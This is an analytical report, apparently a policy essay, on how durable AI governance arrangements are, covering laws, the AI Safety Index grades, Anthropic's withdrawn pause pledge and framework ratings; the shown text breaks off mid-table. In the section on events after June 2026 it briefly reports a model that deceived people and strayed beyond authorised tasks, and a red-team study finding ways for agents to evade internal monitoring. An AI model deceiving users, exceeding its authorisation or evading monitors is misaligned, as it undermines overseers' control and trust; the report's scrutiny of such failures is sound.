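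Repealing the Act would require a vote in parliament, but officials have said they may extend the grace period. The executive can therefore keep the Act from having much effect while it remains law.

Parliament is also still revising the Act. An amendment on public purchasing of AI and support for vulnerable users took effect in July (Edaily, 2026, *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는*). Members proposed nine more between 22 June and 3 August (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security, and another would relax the labelling requirements for AI-edited images.

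### Legal form and survival

The table is current as of late 2026. "Nobody" means no single official can repeal the rule, though a court could still strike down a statute.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Who can reverse it alone | In force from | Changes since | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order on AI, 2023 | Executive order | The president | 30 October 2023 | Revocation on 20 January 2025 | No federal reporting duty under the order; its threshold lives on in state laws |
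| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISSI | Unit of the Commerce Department | The administration | 2023 | Two new names, a new mandate, closer White House control | Voluntary testing before release |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body founded without a statute | The government | November 2023 | New name | Testing, on a larger budget than the US center's |
| EU AI Act | EU regulation | Nobody | 1 August 2024, in stages | Delay of high-risk duties; two new bans | Bans and duties for general-purpose models; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
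| Colorado AI Act, 2024 | State statute | Nobody | Never | Repeal and replacement in May 2026 | Narrower law from 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | National statute | Nobody, but officials can extend the grace period | 22 January 2026 | Limited amendments in July 2026 | Legal duties, without penalties during the grace period |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | Nobody | 1 January 2026 | New York's adoption of its thresholds | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
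| New York's RAISE Act | State statute | Nobody | 1 January 2027 | Amendments in March 2026 | Similar duties, with faster incident reports |

Legal form affects how a rule can end. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order with one signature. The EU needed more than eight months and the agreement of its Parliament and member states to delay its rules. Opponents of Colorado's law needed two years to succeed, although the governor shared many of their doubts.

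But a safeguard's legal form did not determine whether it stayed in use. Voluntary testing in the United States has continued since 2024, while the duties in Colorado's statute never applied to anyone.

Timing may matter as much. The EU, Colorado and New York all softened parts of their laws before those parts applied. Companies facing a new duty have a strong reason to lobby against it, because they haven't yet paid to comply. Once they have, they gain less from repeal and may want their competitors to bear the same cost. If this is right, a statute is most likely to be weakened or repealed between its signing and its first deadline. This doesn't explain every case, since Trump revoked the 2023 order after some of its duties had been in force for about a year.

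These cases cannot show how often AI rules of each kind survive. One of the five statutes in the table has been repealed, or 20%. Counting the EU's delay and New York's lower penalties as failures too would give a failure rate of 60%. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around the 20% figure would run from under 1% to 72%.

These cases are also not a random sample. The EU and Colorado laws are included partly because legislators changed them, and laws nobody has tried to change attract less attention. The cases are not independent of each other either. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, reshaped the AI Safety Institute and opposed Colorado's law in court, and New York borrowed its thresholds from California.

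The oldest arrangement in the table dates from October 2023, and several have never faced a leader who wanted to undo them. SB 53, for instance, has been in force for less than a year, all of it under Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed it and leaves office in January 2027.

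## The AI Safety Index: company grades and withdrawn promises to pause

California now requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but the companies still decide what to promise in them. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise that it would pause, whatever its competitors did, if its safety measures fell behind its models. The AI Safety Index, which grades AI companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3, gave Anthropic 2.67 before the change and 2.66 after.

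The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

### How reviewers grade a company

The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies. Institute staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, testing by outsiders |
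| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety tests, serious incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Risk thresholds, measures to limit risk |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published rules for models' behaviour, lobbying |

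Most of the evidence is public. The institute also sends each company a 35-question survey, mainly about information that companies rarely disclose. Seven outside experts on AI safety and governance read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and not every expert grades every domain.

Each letter grade has a numerical value, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. Each domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

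Suppose five reviewers give an invented company, Halden, a B (3.0), a B− (2.7), a C+ (2.3) and two Cs (2.0 each) for its safety framework. The domain score is the average, 2.4, which counts as a C+. The institute appears to always round down to the next letter grade, since it gives a C to a published score of 2.28.

Reviewers grade each company against written standards, so adding a company doesn't change the other companies' scores, whereas additions to the AGILE Index changed existing scores. But the standards leave a lot to reviewers' judgment, which makes the index a perception-based measure. The standards can also become stricter over time. The institute expects a company's existential safety plans to become more sophisticated as its ambitions grow, so an unchanged plan could earn a lower grade two years later.

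### The grades over four editions

Seven experts graded six companies for the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*. The 2024 grades come from the United Nations University and, for Meta, from Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The table shows six of the companies the institute has graded since then.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
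|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies graded | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D− | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

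The indicators and the review panel changed between editions. After the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the institute dropped two one-off tests of how well models resist attack and added a set of repeatable safety tests. It also added three indicators on international commitments and moved lobbying from the governance category to information sharing. In 2026 it added serious incidents and military use to the current harms category. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined.

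OpenAI's fall from C+ to C is too small to mean much. Its score dropped by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3, and one passage of the 2026 report still lists its grade as C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes no margin of error, but a rough estimate is possible. If five reviewers grade each domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7, the standard error of the overall score is about 0.13. The error would be larger if reviewers who are harsh in one domain are harsh in all of them. Replacing one of the five with someone who grades a full letter lower would reduce every company's score by 0.2.

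DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 in the December edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and fell by 0.55 in the 2026 edition. It had no published safety framework in any of the editions compared. For the December edition, the institute began giving reviewers an explanation of Chinese AI rules, which may have helped DeepSeek and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, whose score rose from 0.62 to 1.12. Both scores fell in 2026, even though the institute kept the explanation. The new panel and indicators may explain much of DeepSeek's fall.

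Meta's rise and xAI's fall look more substantial. Meta answered this survey after skipping the previous one, and its information sharing grade rose from D− to D+. It also published a fuller safety framework. For the first time, xAI did not return the survey, and its information sharing grade fell from C to D. Taking part in the survey is one of the ten indicators in the information sharing domain.

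The missing survey response cannot explain all of xAI's fall, because its governance grade also dropped from D to F even though the institute reused xAI's earlier answers about whistleblowing. Reviewers criticised "gaping holes" in xAI's testing and cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to create sexual images of minors. A reader who sees only the F can't tell how much of it reflects worse practice rather than the unanswered survey.

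### The promise Anthropic withdrew

The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety framework, the first Responsible Scaling Policy, defined AI Safety Levels, which set stricter protections for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level its models were about to reach, regardless of what anyone else did.

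Version 3.0 replaced this with a conditional promise. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic now says it will delay development and deployment as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

| Situation | 2023 policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures are ready | Continue | Continue |
| Not ready, and Anthropic has a significant lead | Pause or delay | Delay as needed |
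| Not ready, and competitors are close | Pause or delay | May continue |

A promise to pause matters most in the case in the last row, because a company with close competitors has the strongest reason to keep going. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead. The institute considered Anthropic's Mythos model the strongest in existence in mid-2026, but the strongest model may be only slightly ahead of its competitors.

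Anthropic said it made the change because the danger depends on what all leading developers do. If one company holds back while less careful competitors carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over the technology. Anthropic therefore argued that adopting strong safeguards regardless of what competitors do could be counterproductive. It now publishes one list of measures it will take by itself and another of more ambitious measures it recommends for the whole industry.

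The current text, version 3.2 from April 2026, applies the same reasoning to individual decisions. Anthropic may justify going ahead with a model partly by arguing that it adds little to the risk competitors already create. If this argument plays a major role, both the board and an independent trust must approve the decision. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy can approve it themselves.

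Anthropic now also promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to check whether it has followed its own procedures. The reviewer does not judge whether Anthropic's decisions were safe.

One member of the institute's panel replied that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also objected to making the promises conditional. If two companies each promise to stop only when the other does, both can continue indefinitely without breaking their word. In mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development. Google DeepMind's chief executive had said earlier that year, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting, that he would support a pause. But none of the three offered to stop first, and all wanted several companies, including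 some in China, to stop at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify.

The Future of Life Institute quotes Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on the panel, as saying that companies plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell is right that Anthropic's policy no longer obliges it to stop if its risk assessment is bad. But his statement overstates what Anthropic wrote, because the company must still assess the risks and publish its reasons for going ahead.

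Anthropic's argument has some merit. A pause by one company could let others get ahead, and a promise that the company no longer intended to keep would have misled the public. But a company that paused alone already risked falling behind in 2023, when the race between developers was well under way. The original promise was valuable because Anthropic accepted that risk. It lasted about two and a half years, until Anthropic changed its mind.

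### Similar changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Three other companies have weakened their commitments too.

| | Earlier wording | Current wording |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only models with a risk score of "medium" or below after safeguards can be deployed | Halts development at the highest risk level until safeguards are specified, but may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky system without comparable ones |
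| Google DeepMind | "We would put on hold" deployment or development, later softened to "may" | No commitment to pause |
| Meta | "Stop" development at the critical risk level | "Develop with mitigations" |

OpenAI may make such an adjustment only if it acknowledges the change publicly, keeps the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and still provides more protection than the competitor does. These conditions make its exception narrower than Anthropic's, although OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

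OpenAI adopted its current framework in April 2025, so reviewers already had it for the July 2025 edition of the index. Meta's new framework dates from April 2026. It also replaced "Do not release" at the second-highest risk level with "Deploy with mitigations", and it added loss of control to the risks that Meta assesses. A reviewer could reasonably conclude that the new framework covers more risks but commits Meta to less.

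### Why Anthropic's grade did not fall

Part of the answer is that each domain makes up a sixth of the overall score, so losing a full letter in one domain lowers the total by only about 0.17 points. If a reviewer weighted the four safety framework indicators equally, losing a full letter on one of them would lower the total by about 0.04 points. Even with an F in the whole safety framework domain, Anthropic would have scored about 2.2 points and received a C, just behind OpenAI.

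But Anthropic did not lose any points for its safety framework. Its grade in that domain rose.

| Anthropic | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | B | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C+ | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C | C+ | B− |
| Existential safety | D | D | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | A− | B− | B |
| Information sharing | A− | A− | B+ |

Between December 2025 and July 2026, four grades rose and two fell, but the changes almost cancelled out. Three of the four companies that reviewers criticised for retreating from their promises kept or improved their safety framework grades. Meta's rose from D+ to C− and OpenAI's stayed at C+, while Google DeepMind's fell from C+ to C.

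The written standard for the domain helps explain this. To earn an A, a company needs a comprehensive framework with clear risks, thresholds, safeguards, governance and documentation. The standard does not cover whether the company must stop when it crosses a threshold, or how easily it can rewrite the framework. Reviewers praised Anthropic's definitions, risk tiers, accountable officer and outside reviews. Under this standard, a longer and better organised document can deserve a higher grade even if its promise is weaker.

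Reviewers choose their own weights, so they could have counted the withdrawn promise more heavily. Some may have done so but been outweighed by the other reviewers. The change of panel may also have raised the average. The institute does not publish individual grades, so outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart.

### Structure, promises and conduct

The 37 indicators also differ in how useful they could be for predicting a safeguard's future. The table groups them by what they mainly record and shows each group's share of the total score, assuming equal weights within each domain.

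| What the indicators record | Number | Share of the total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable structure | 1 | 4% | Legal form, power to remove directors |
| Written promises | 10 | 34% | Safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies, signed pledges |
| Recent conduct | 26 | 62% | Testing, incidents, research, lobbying |

The boundaries are not exact. The indicator for reporting serious incidents, for example, covers both commitments and past behaviour. Written promises can also become legally binding, because California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But a company may change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days, so the law does not prevent a change like Anthropic's.

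For whistleblowing, the institute examines both a company's written policy and its record. It scored Meta's policy at 4.7 out of 10, not far behind Anthropic's 5.7, the best of the nine. Meta's record includes an emergency ruling it obtained that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her critical memoir, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. When reviewers judge a company's record, the institute tells them to weigh evidence from the past 24 months twice as heavily as older cases, to reward reform. That is sensible for a grade of current conduct, but it makes the grade follow recent events more closely.

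Only one indicator covers company structure, which includes the arrangements most likely to last if management changes its mind. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, has five members with no financial stake in the company. Over time, the trust gains the power to choose and remove more of the board, eventually a majority.

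A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust arrangement, and a sale of shares to the public could alter who holds those votes. The trust was also in place when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, so having a trust was not enough to preserve the promise. This does not show that the trust is powerless, because its members may have agreed with the decision.

OpenAI offers better evidence that a structure can bind a company's leaders. It began as a nonprofit, which later controlled a business with capped profits. In December 2024 the leadership proposed to free the business from the nonprofit's control, saying it needed to raise money. Critics asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and in May 2025 OpenAI dropped that part of the plan. The business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, with the nonprofit still in control. Some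 critics think the new form weakens that control, but the leaders did not get everything they wanted. Outsiders also had a legal route for objecting, while nobody had a comparable way to challenge Anthropic's new policy.

A company can also quietly give up its legal form. xAI became a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up the status in May 2024, but was still claiming it in court a year later. The other six companies are ordinary businesses or, like Google DeepMind, part of one.

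### The institute's limits and its campaigns

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control most of the evidence. It has to assume that their official reports are truthful, and often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. It can't assess how well companies protect their models from theft, for instance, because they rarely publish the details. It also warns that safety tests understate real harm and that safety culture is hard to measure. Letting experts choose their own weights uses their knowledge but makes the grades less consistent.

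The institute also campaigns for limits on AI development. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause in training large AI models, which drew 30,000 signatures, according to TIME. In October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. One of the index's indicators records whether a company has endorsed that statement, and another whether it answered the institute's own survey. With equal weights, these two indicators make up 3.3% of the total. Going from an F to an A+ on both would add about 0.14 points, more than four times the drop that took OpenAI below a C+.

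Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several reviewers, including Russell and David Krueger of the University of Montreal, share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. This may make the grades harsher overall, but it does not obviously favour one company over another. Reviewers who want an industry-wide pause would have had reason to mark Anthropic down for its new policy, yet its safety framework grade rose.

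The French company Mistral, which came last with a score of 0.33, told Axios that the index penalises developers who let anyone download and modify their models. This criticism is fair for some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing safeguards. But the institute also gives open models credit for helping outside researchers, and openness does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework.

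The Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies, much as the World Bank did with Doing Business. This pressure may be having some effect. In July 2025 the institute urged Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by early 2026 the company had done so. A new California law protecting employees who report serious dangers took effect around the same time and could also explain the decision.

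### Events after the evidence date

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Later events have tested several of the policies it graded.

Reviewers had criticised OpenAI for allowing its leaders to override its internal safety group, but in September the company shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of safety tests. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It reportedly deceived people more and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

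The decision is good evidence of how OpenAI behaved in 2026, but weaker evidence that the company was constrained, because it applied its own standards and could have changed them. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. A harder test would be a similar decision about a model that OpenAI could not replace for a year while competitors moved ahead.

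The institute can also miss problems because it relies on public evidence. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) that two researchers with three weeks of deep access had tested OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by trial and error. It has since extended monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models. Internal monitoring is one of the index's indicators, but a reviewer reading public documents and survey answers could hardly have found these gaps.

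Anthropic's new policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In November, the company announced in its amended S-1 filing (2026), a document for its planned share sale, that it had met this threshold. It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Under version 3.2, reaching the threshold leads to measures such as closer monitoring of internal AI development, tests of the company's own safeguards and a published risk report with outside scrutiny. It does not require a pause, whereas the 2023 promise would have required one if the matching protections had not been ready. Outsiders cannot tell whether those protections would have been ready, so the case does not prove that the old promise would have stopped anything. Anthropic did, however, reach a serious threshold nine months after removing its obligation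 to pause unilaterally.

METR, an outside evaluator, received internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

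In June, days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the US government used export controls to impose a suspension on the company. The suspension had nothing to do with the promises in Anthropic's safety framework. It did not keep the company off the market for long, since Anthropic released a newer version, Claude Fable 5.2, in November.

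## Ratings of company safety frameworks and transparency

The Future of Life Institute used indicators from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, to grade safety frameworks, but the institute's own reviewers assigned the grades. SaferAI also publishes its own scores, which rate only the text of each framework. Other researchers score what companies disclose about their models, or whether companies kept their promises. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

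### How SaferAI scores a framework

In December 2025, SaferAI published a study of 12 companies that had written safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Its 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four equally weighted dimensions.

| Dimension | Example of a criterion | Median score | Score for combining the best provisions |
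|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A process for finding unknown risks | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Measurable thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Proof that safeguards are strong enough | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | A board committee that oversees risk decisions | 20% | 75% |

SaferAI scores each criterion from 0%, if the framework does not mention the subject, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. A score of 50% means the framework gives decent information but leaves important gaps. A promise that a company "will" do something usually scores higher than a statement that it "may". One researcher scored each framework, and two others then checked the result. SaferAI published its reasons with quotations from the frameworks, so outsiders can dispute a particular score, which they can't do with the confidential grades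 in the AI Safety Index.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), the Emirati company G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, so most could improve a great deal by adopting provisions that other companies already have.

The scores are low partly because SaferAI sets a high standard, asking for practices that older industries developed over decades. In an earlier exercise, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies' published safety policies with practices that the UK government had recommended in 2023, and gave Google DeepMind 75% and Meta 48%. SaferAI suggests that the gap in governance is mostly a failure to adopt known practices, such as internal audit, but good methods for risk analysis may not exist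 yet.

### A promise to stop, scored for two companies

One of the 65 criteria is whether a company will pause development if it can't achieve the required safeguards. OpenAI and xAI received the same score on it for very different promises.

| | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | Halt further development at the critical capability level | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are unjustifiable |
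| Main weakness | Does not cover withdrawing a model already in use | Lets xAI decide whether to act |
| Score on the criterion | 50% | 50% |
| Contribution to the overall score | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

The criterion has 20% of the weight in its group, the group has 65% of its dimension, and the dimension has 25% of the total:

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25%

Both companies score about 1.6 points, half of 3.25. OpenAI's promise is firmer but narrower, so the equal scores are defensible as a summary of the text. They are less useful for predicting what each company would do under pressure. xAI could keep a dangerous system running without breaking its promise, while OpenAI would have to break its promise, rewrite it or invoke its exception for competitors' releases.

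Anthropic also scored 50% on this criterion, for the version of its policy that still contained the unilateral promise to pause. With the same weights, a score of zero would have lowered its total by 1.6 points and put it just behind OpenAI. Anthropic scored zero on the criterion for a management risk committee, and could have regained nearly all of those points by describing one. G42's score of 90% on that criterion was worth 1.4 points.

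SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. By then Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published new frameworks. A company's total score can hide such changes, so the scores on individual criteria, especially the one on stopping development, are more useful for comparing the two rounds.

### Promises that outsiders cannot check

SaferAI concludes that the frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments. Many companies promise stronger safeguards once a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone planning an attack, but do not define "meaningful". Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for numerical capability thresholds. None scored more than 10% for numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

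Google DeepMind made one of its thresholds harder to check in 2025. Version 2.0 of its framework described AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Version 3.0 refers only to acceleration "from historical rates", so an evaluator who found that research at the company had doubled in speed would have no figure to compare this with.

Version 3.0 also replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute wrote in 2026 that it was still unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of its executives.

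xAI's framework changed in a similar way between its draft of February 2025 and the final version that August. The draft committed xAI to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. The final version says that xAI "may" give outside testers more information and "may" notify law enforcement. xAI also removed some specific capability thresholds. In July, between the two versions, it had released Grok 4, whose cyber capabilities exceeded thresholds in the draft. Because that document was only a draft, xAI had not broken a final commitment.

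SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause. Published reasons help outsiders judge whether a company has learned something or is weakening its commitments. Without them, even a sound revision looks suspicious. A company may also simplify its public document while keeping stricter rules internally, and a rating based on the public text would miss those rules.

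The law may encourage companies to write vague frameworks. A precise promise earns a company more points from SaferAI but exposes it to more legal risk, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. This does not show that any company chose vague wording for legal reasons, but the incentive will grow as more governments make frameworks enforceable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks have already served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the EU.

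Some parts of a framework last longer than others. In 2023 Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update its policy regularly. According to GovAI, these procedural commitments remained through version 2.2, and the current policy still gives the responsible officer a role in approving decisions. They outlasted the promise to pause, perhaps because they were much easier to keep. A count of surviving commitments would be misleading if only the easy ones survived.

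### Other ways to grade the same documents

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares frameworks by the elements they contain, such as oversight to make sure the company follows its policy and a process for updating the policy. This comparison is easier to reproduce than a percentage score, but it shows little about how strong each element is. The presence of an element is also weak evidence of durability, since a company can use its update process to delete a safeguard.

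*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) addresses more directly whether companies will keep their promises. It proposes grades from A to F on seven criteria with 21 indicators. Some of the criteria concern adherence, including whether the commitments are feasible and whether the people responsible have enough power to carry them out. A framework could describe excellent safeguards and still get a poor grade if nobody had the authority or budget to apply them. Assessing this properly would require evidence from inside the company, and the paper suggests audits as one way to apply the rubric.

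Scores can also change when a rater reviews different documents. In SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, Anthropic led six companies with 2.2 out of 5 and xAI came last with 0, according to Time. Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta that year, but Meta overtook it in the next round. SaferAI had counted research papers and model documentation in 2024 but later considered only the companies' safety frameworks, although Semafor, which reported the reversal, described the two rounds as the same analysis. The narrower scope probably hurt Google DeepMind, which publishes a lot of research, so the reversal is weak evidence that Meta's safety practices had overtaken Google DeepMind's.

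In the December 2025 study, Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The reviewers for the AI Safety Index, who started from SaferAI's indicators, later graded newer frameworks from both companies and put Google DeepMind slightly ahead. These percentages depend on judgment, so a one-point difference should not decide which company a reader trusts more.

SaferAI also had a possible conflict of interest because, as it disclosed, it had helped write the framework of G42, which ranked third. Advising a company may improve its framework, in which case a higher score would be fair. SaferAI also published detailed reasons for its scores, so others can check whether it treated G42 generously.

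### What companies disclose about their models

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are general-purpose models such as the one behind a chatbot. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model can do and how people use it. A company earns one point for each "yes", whatever the disclosed information shows. For example, it can earn a point by disclosing how much computing power it used for training, regardless of the amount.

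| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from information that companies released during scoring. On average, each company released information relevant to about 17 indicators. This is good evidence that an index can prompt disclosure, but companies might not have released the information, or kept it up to date, without the researchers' request.

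*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), presents the 17-point fall in the average score as a loss of transparency, but about 11 of those points came from a change in which companies were scored. Five companies with an average of 63 in 2024 dropped out, and four with an average of 22 in 2025 joined. Among the nine companies in both editions, the average fell only from 55 to 49.

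The other six points reflect changes in both disclosure and the indicators, because the 2025 edition also added questions about data acquisition, use of the models and monitoring. Two of the nine companies scored much higher than before, with IBM rising from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, so high scores were still possible with the new list. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Some of Meta's fall reflects reduced disclosure, since the company had published a detailed technical report on earlier Llama models but not on Llama 4.

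The averages don't show how much of the six-point difference came from new indicators and how much from reduced disclosure. Researchers would need to score the companies' 2024 disclosures with the 2025 indicators to separate the two. The comparison is also difficult because each edition assesses a company's current flagship model. A company can leave all its old documents online and still lose points by publishing less about its next model.

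The index is useful for studying durability because each new model shows whether the company still follows its earlier practice. Three editions are too few to establish a pattern, but Meta's record shows that a company can disclose a great deal about one model and much less about a later one.

### Whether companies did what they promised

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, and nine more joined later. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights, help people recognise AI-generated content and encourage outsiders to report weaknesses. The commitments were meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

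*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and used it to score all 16 companies on their publicly disclosed behaviour. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%.

The companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that met the rubric, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Companies have legitimate reasons to keep security details secret, but they could publish a summary of an independent audit without helping thieves.

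This study is a better test of companies' promises than a rating of their text, because good wording alone earns no points. It still depends on disclosure, so a company that keeps a promise without saying so can score below one that publicizes partial compliance. The researchers also had to decide what some loosely worded commitments required, and a different but reasonable rubric could have produced different scores.

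Other promises take less interpretation to check, such as the one companies made at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. SaferAI listed Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) among six companies that had failed to publish one. In June 2026, two years after the summit, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from either. Similarly, xAI had said it would share evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

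### What each score can predict

| What the rater scores | What a high score is evidence of | Bearing on whether a practice will continue |
|---|---|---|
| Text of a promise | The company has described safeguards in detail | Some, if the text names a body that can stop management or makes a retreat visible |
| Disclosure | The company has released information about its current model | Some, if it keeps releasing the same information for later models |
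| Performance | Public evidence suggests that the company kept its promise | More, if keeping the promise was costly and the company did so repeatedly |

None of these scores directly measures what would happen if a company's incentives changed. A company can remove a firm commitment from the next version of its framework or stop disclosing information when it releases its next model. It can also keep a promise for years because doing so requires no sacrifice. Its behavior under pressure is the most informative evidence, but such evidence is scarce. For example, a company whose models never cross a dangerous threshold never has to show whether it would pause.

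Companies could also raise all three scores without becoming safer, much as governments changed rules to climb the Doing Business ranking. The easiest way is to describe more procedures. SaferAI acknowledges that it scores the presence of commitments, not their quality. A company could earn points for setting a precise threshold too high for even a dangerous model to reach, or for promising an audit even if it then hires a weak auditor.

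xAI's framework shows that numbers alone do not make a threshold effective. It contains quantitative thresholds for biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. But the Future of Life Institute reports that no procedure connects a breach to a decision about deployment. xAI could add more numbers and look more rigorous while remaining free to release the same models.

A company could raise its transparency score by choosing the easiest or least embarrassing disclosures, because a point for publishing the size of a training run counts as much as a point for publishing evidence of harm to users. It could also score well by honestly describing weak safeguards. Full disclosure would not make a dangerous model safe, though it would help customers and regulators respond.

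Performance scores are harder to improve with words alone, but a company can still improve its score by making promises that are easy to keep or by withdrawing a difficult promise before it has to keep it. For example, Anthropic's old promise to pause is no longer in force, so the company can no longer break it. A study that scored only current commitments could therefore give Anthropic a better record after the change than before, even if its behavior stayed the same.

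## How an AI governance score could show what is likely to last

Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause by publishing a new version of its safety framework, but changing its trust would take a large majority of shareholders. An index can show this difference by giving each arrangement one score for its level (how strong it is now) and another for its durability. A publisher could define durability as the percentage chance that the arrangement will still be in place, without major weakening, in five years.

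The publisher should not average the level and durability scores, because a strict rule that will probably disappear (level 90, durability 10) would get the same 50 as a weak rule that will probably stay (level 10, durability 90).

### An illustration with invented numbers

Arrangement A is a strict executive order that the next president may revoke. Arrangement B is a milder statute.

| | A | B |
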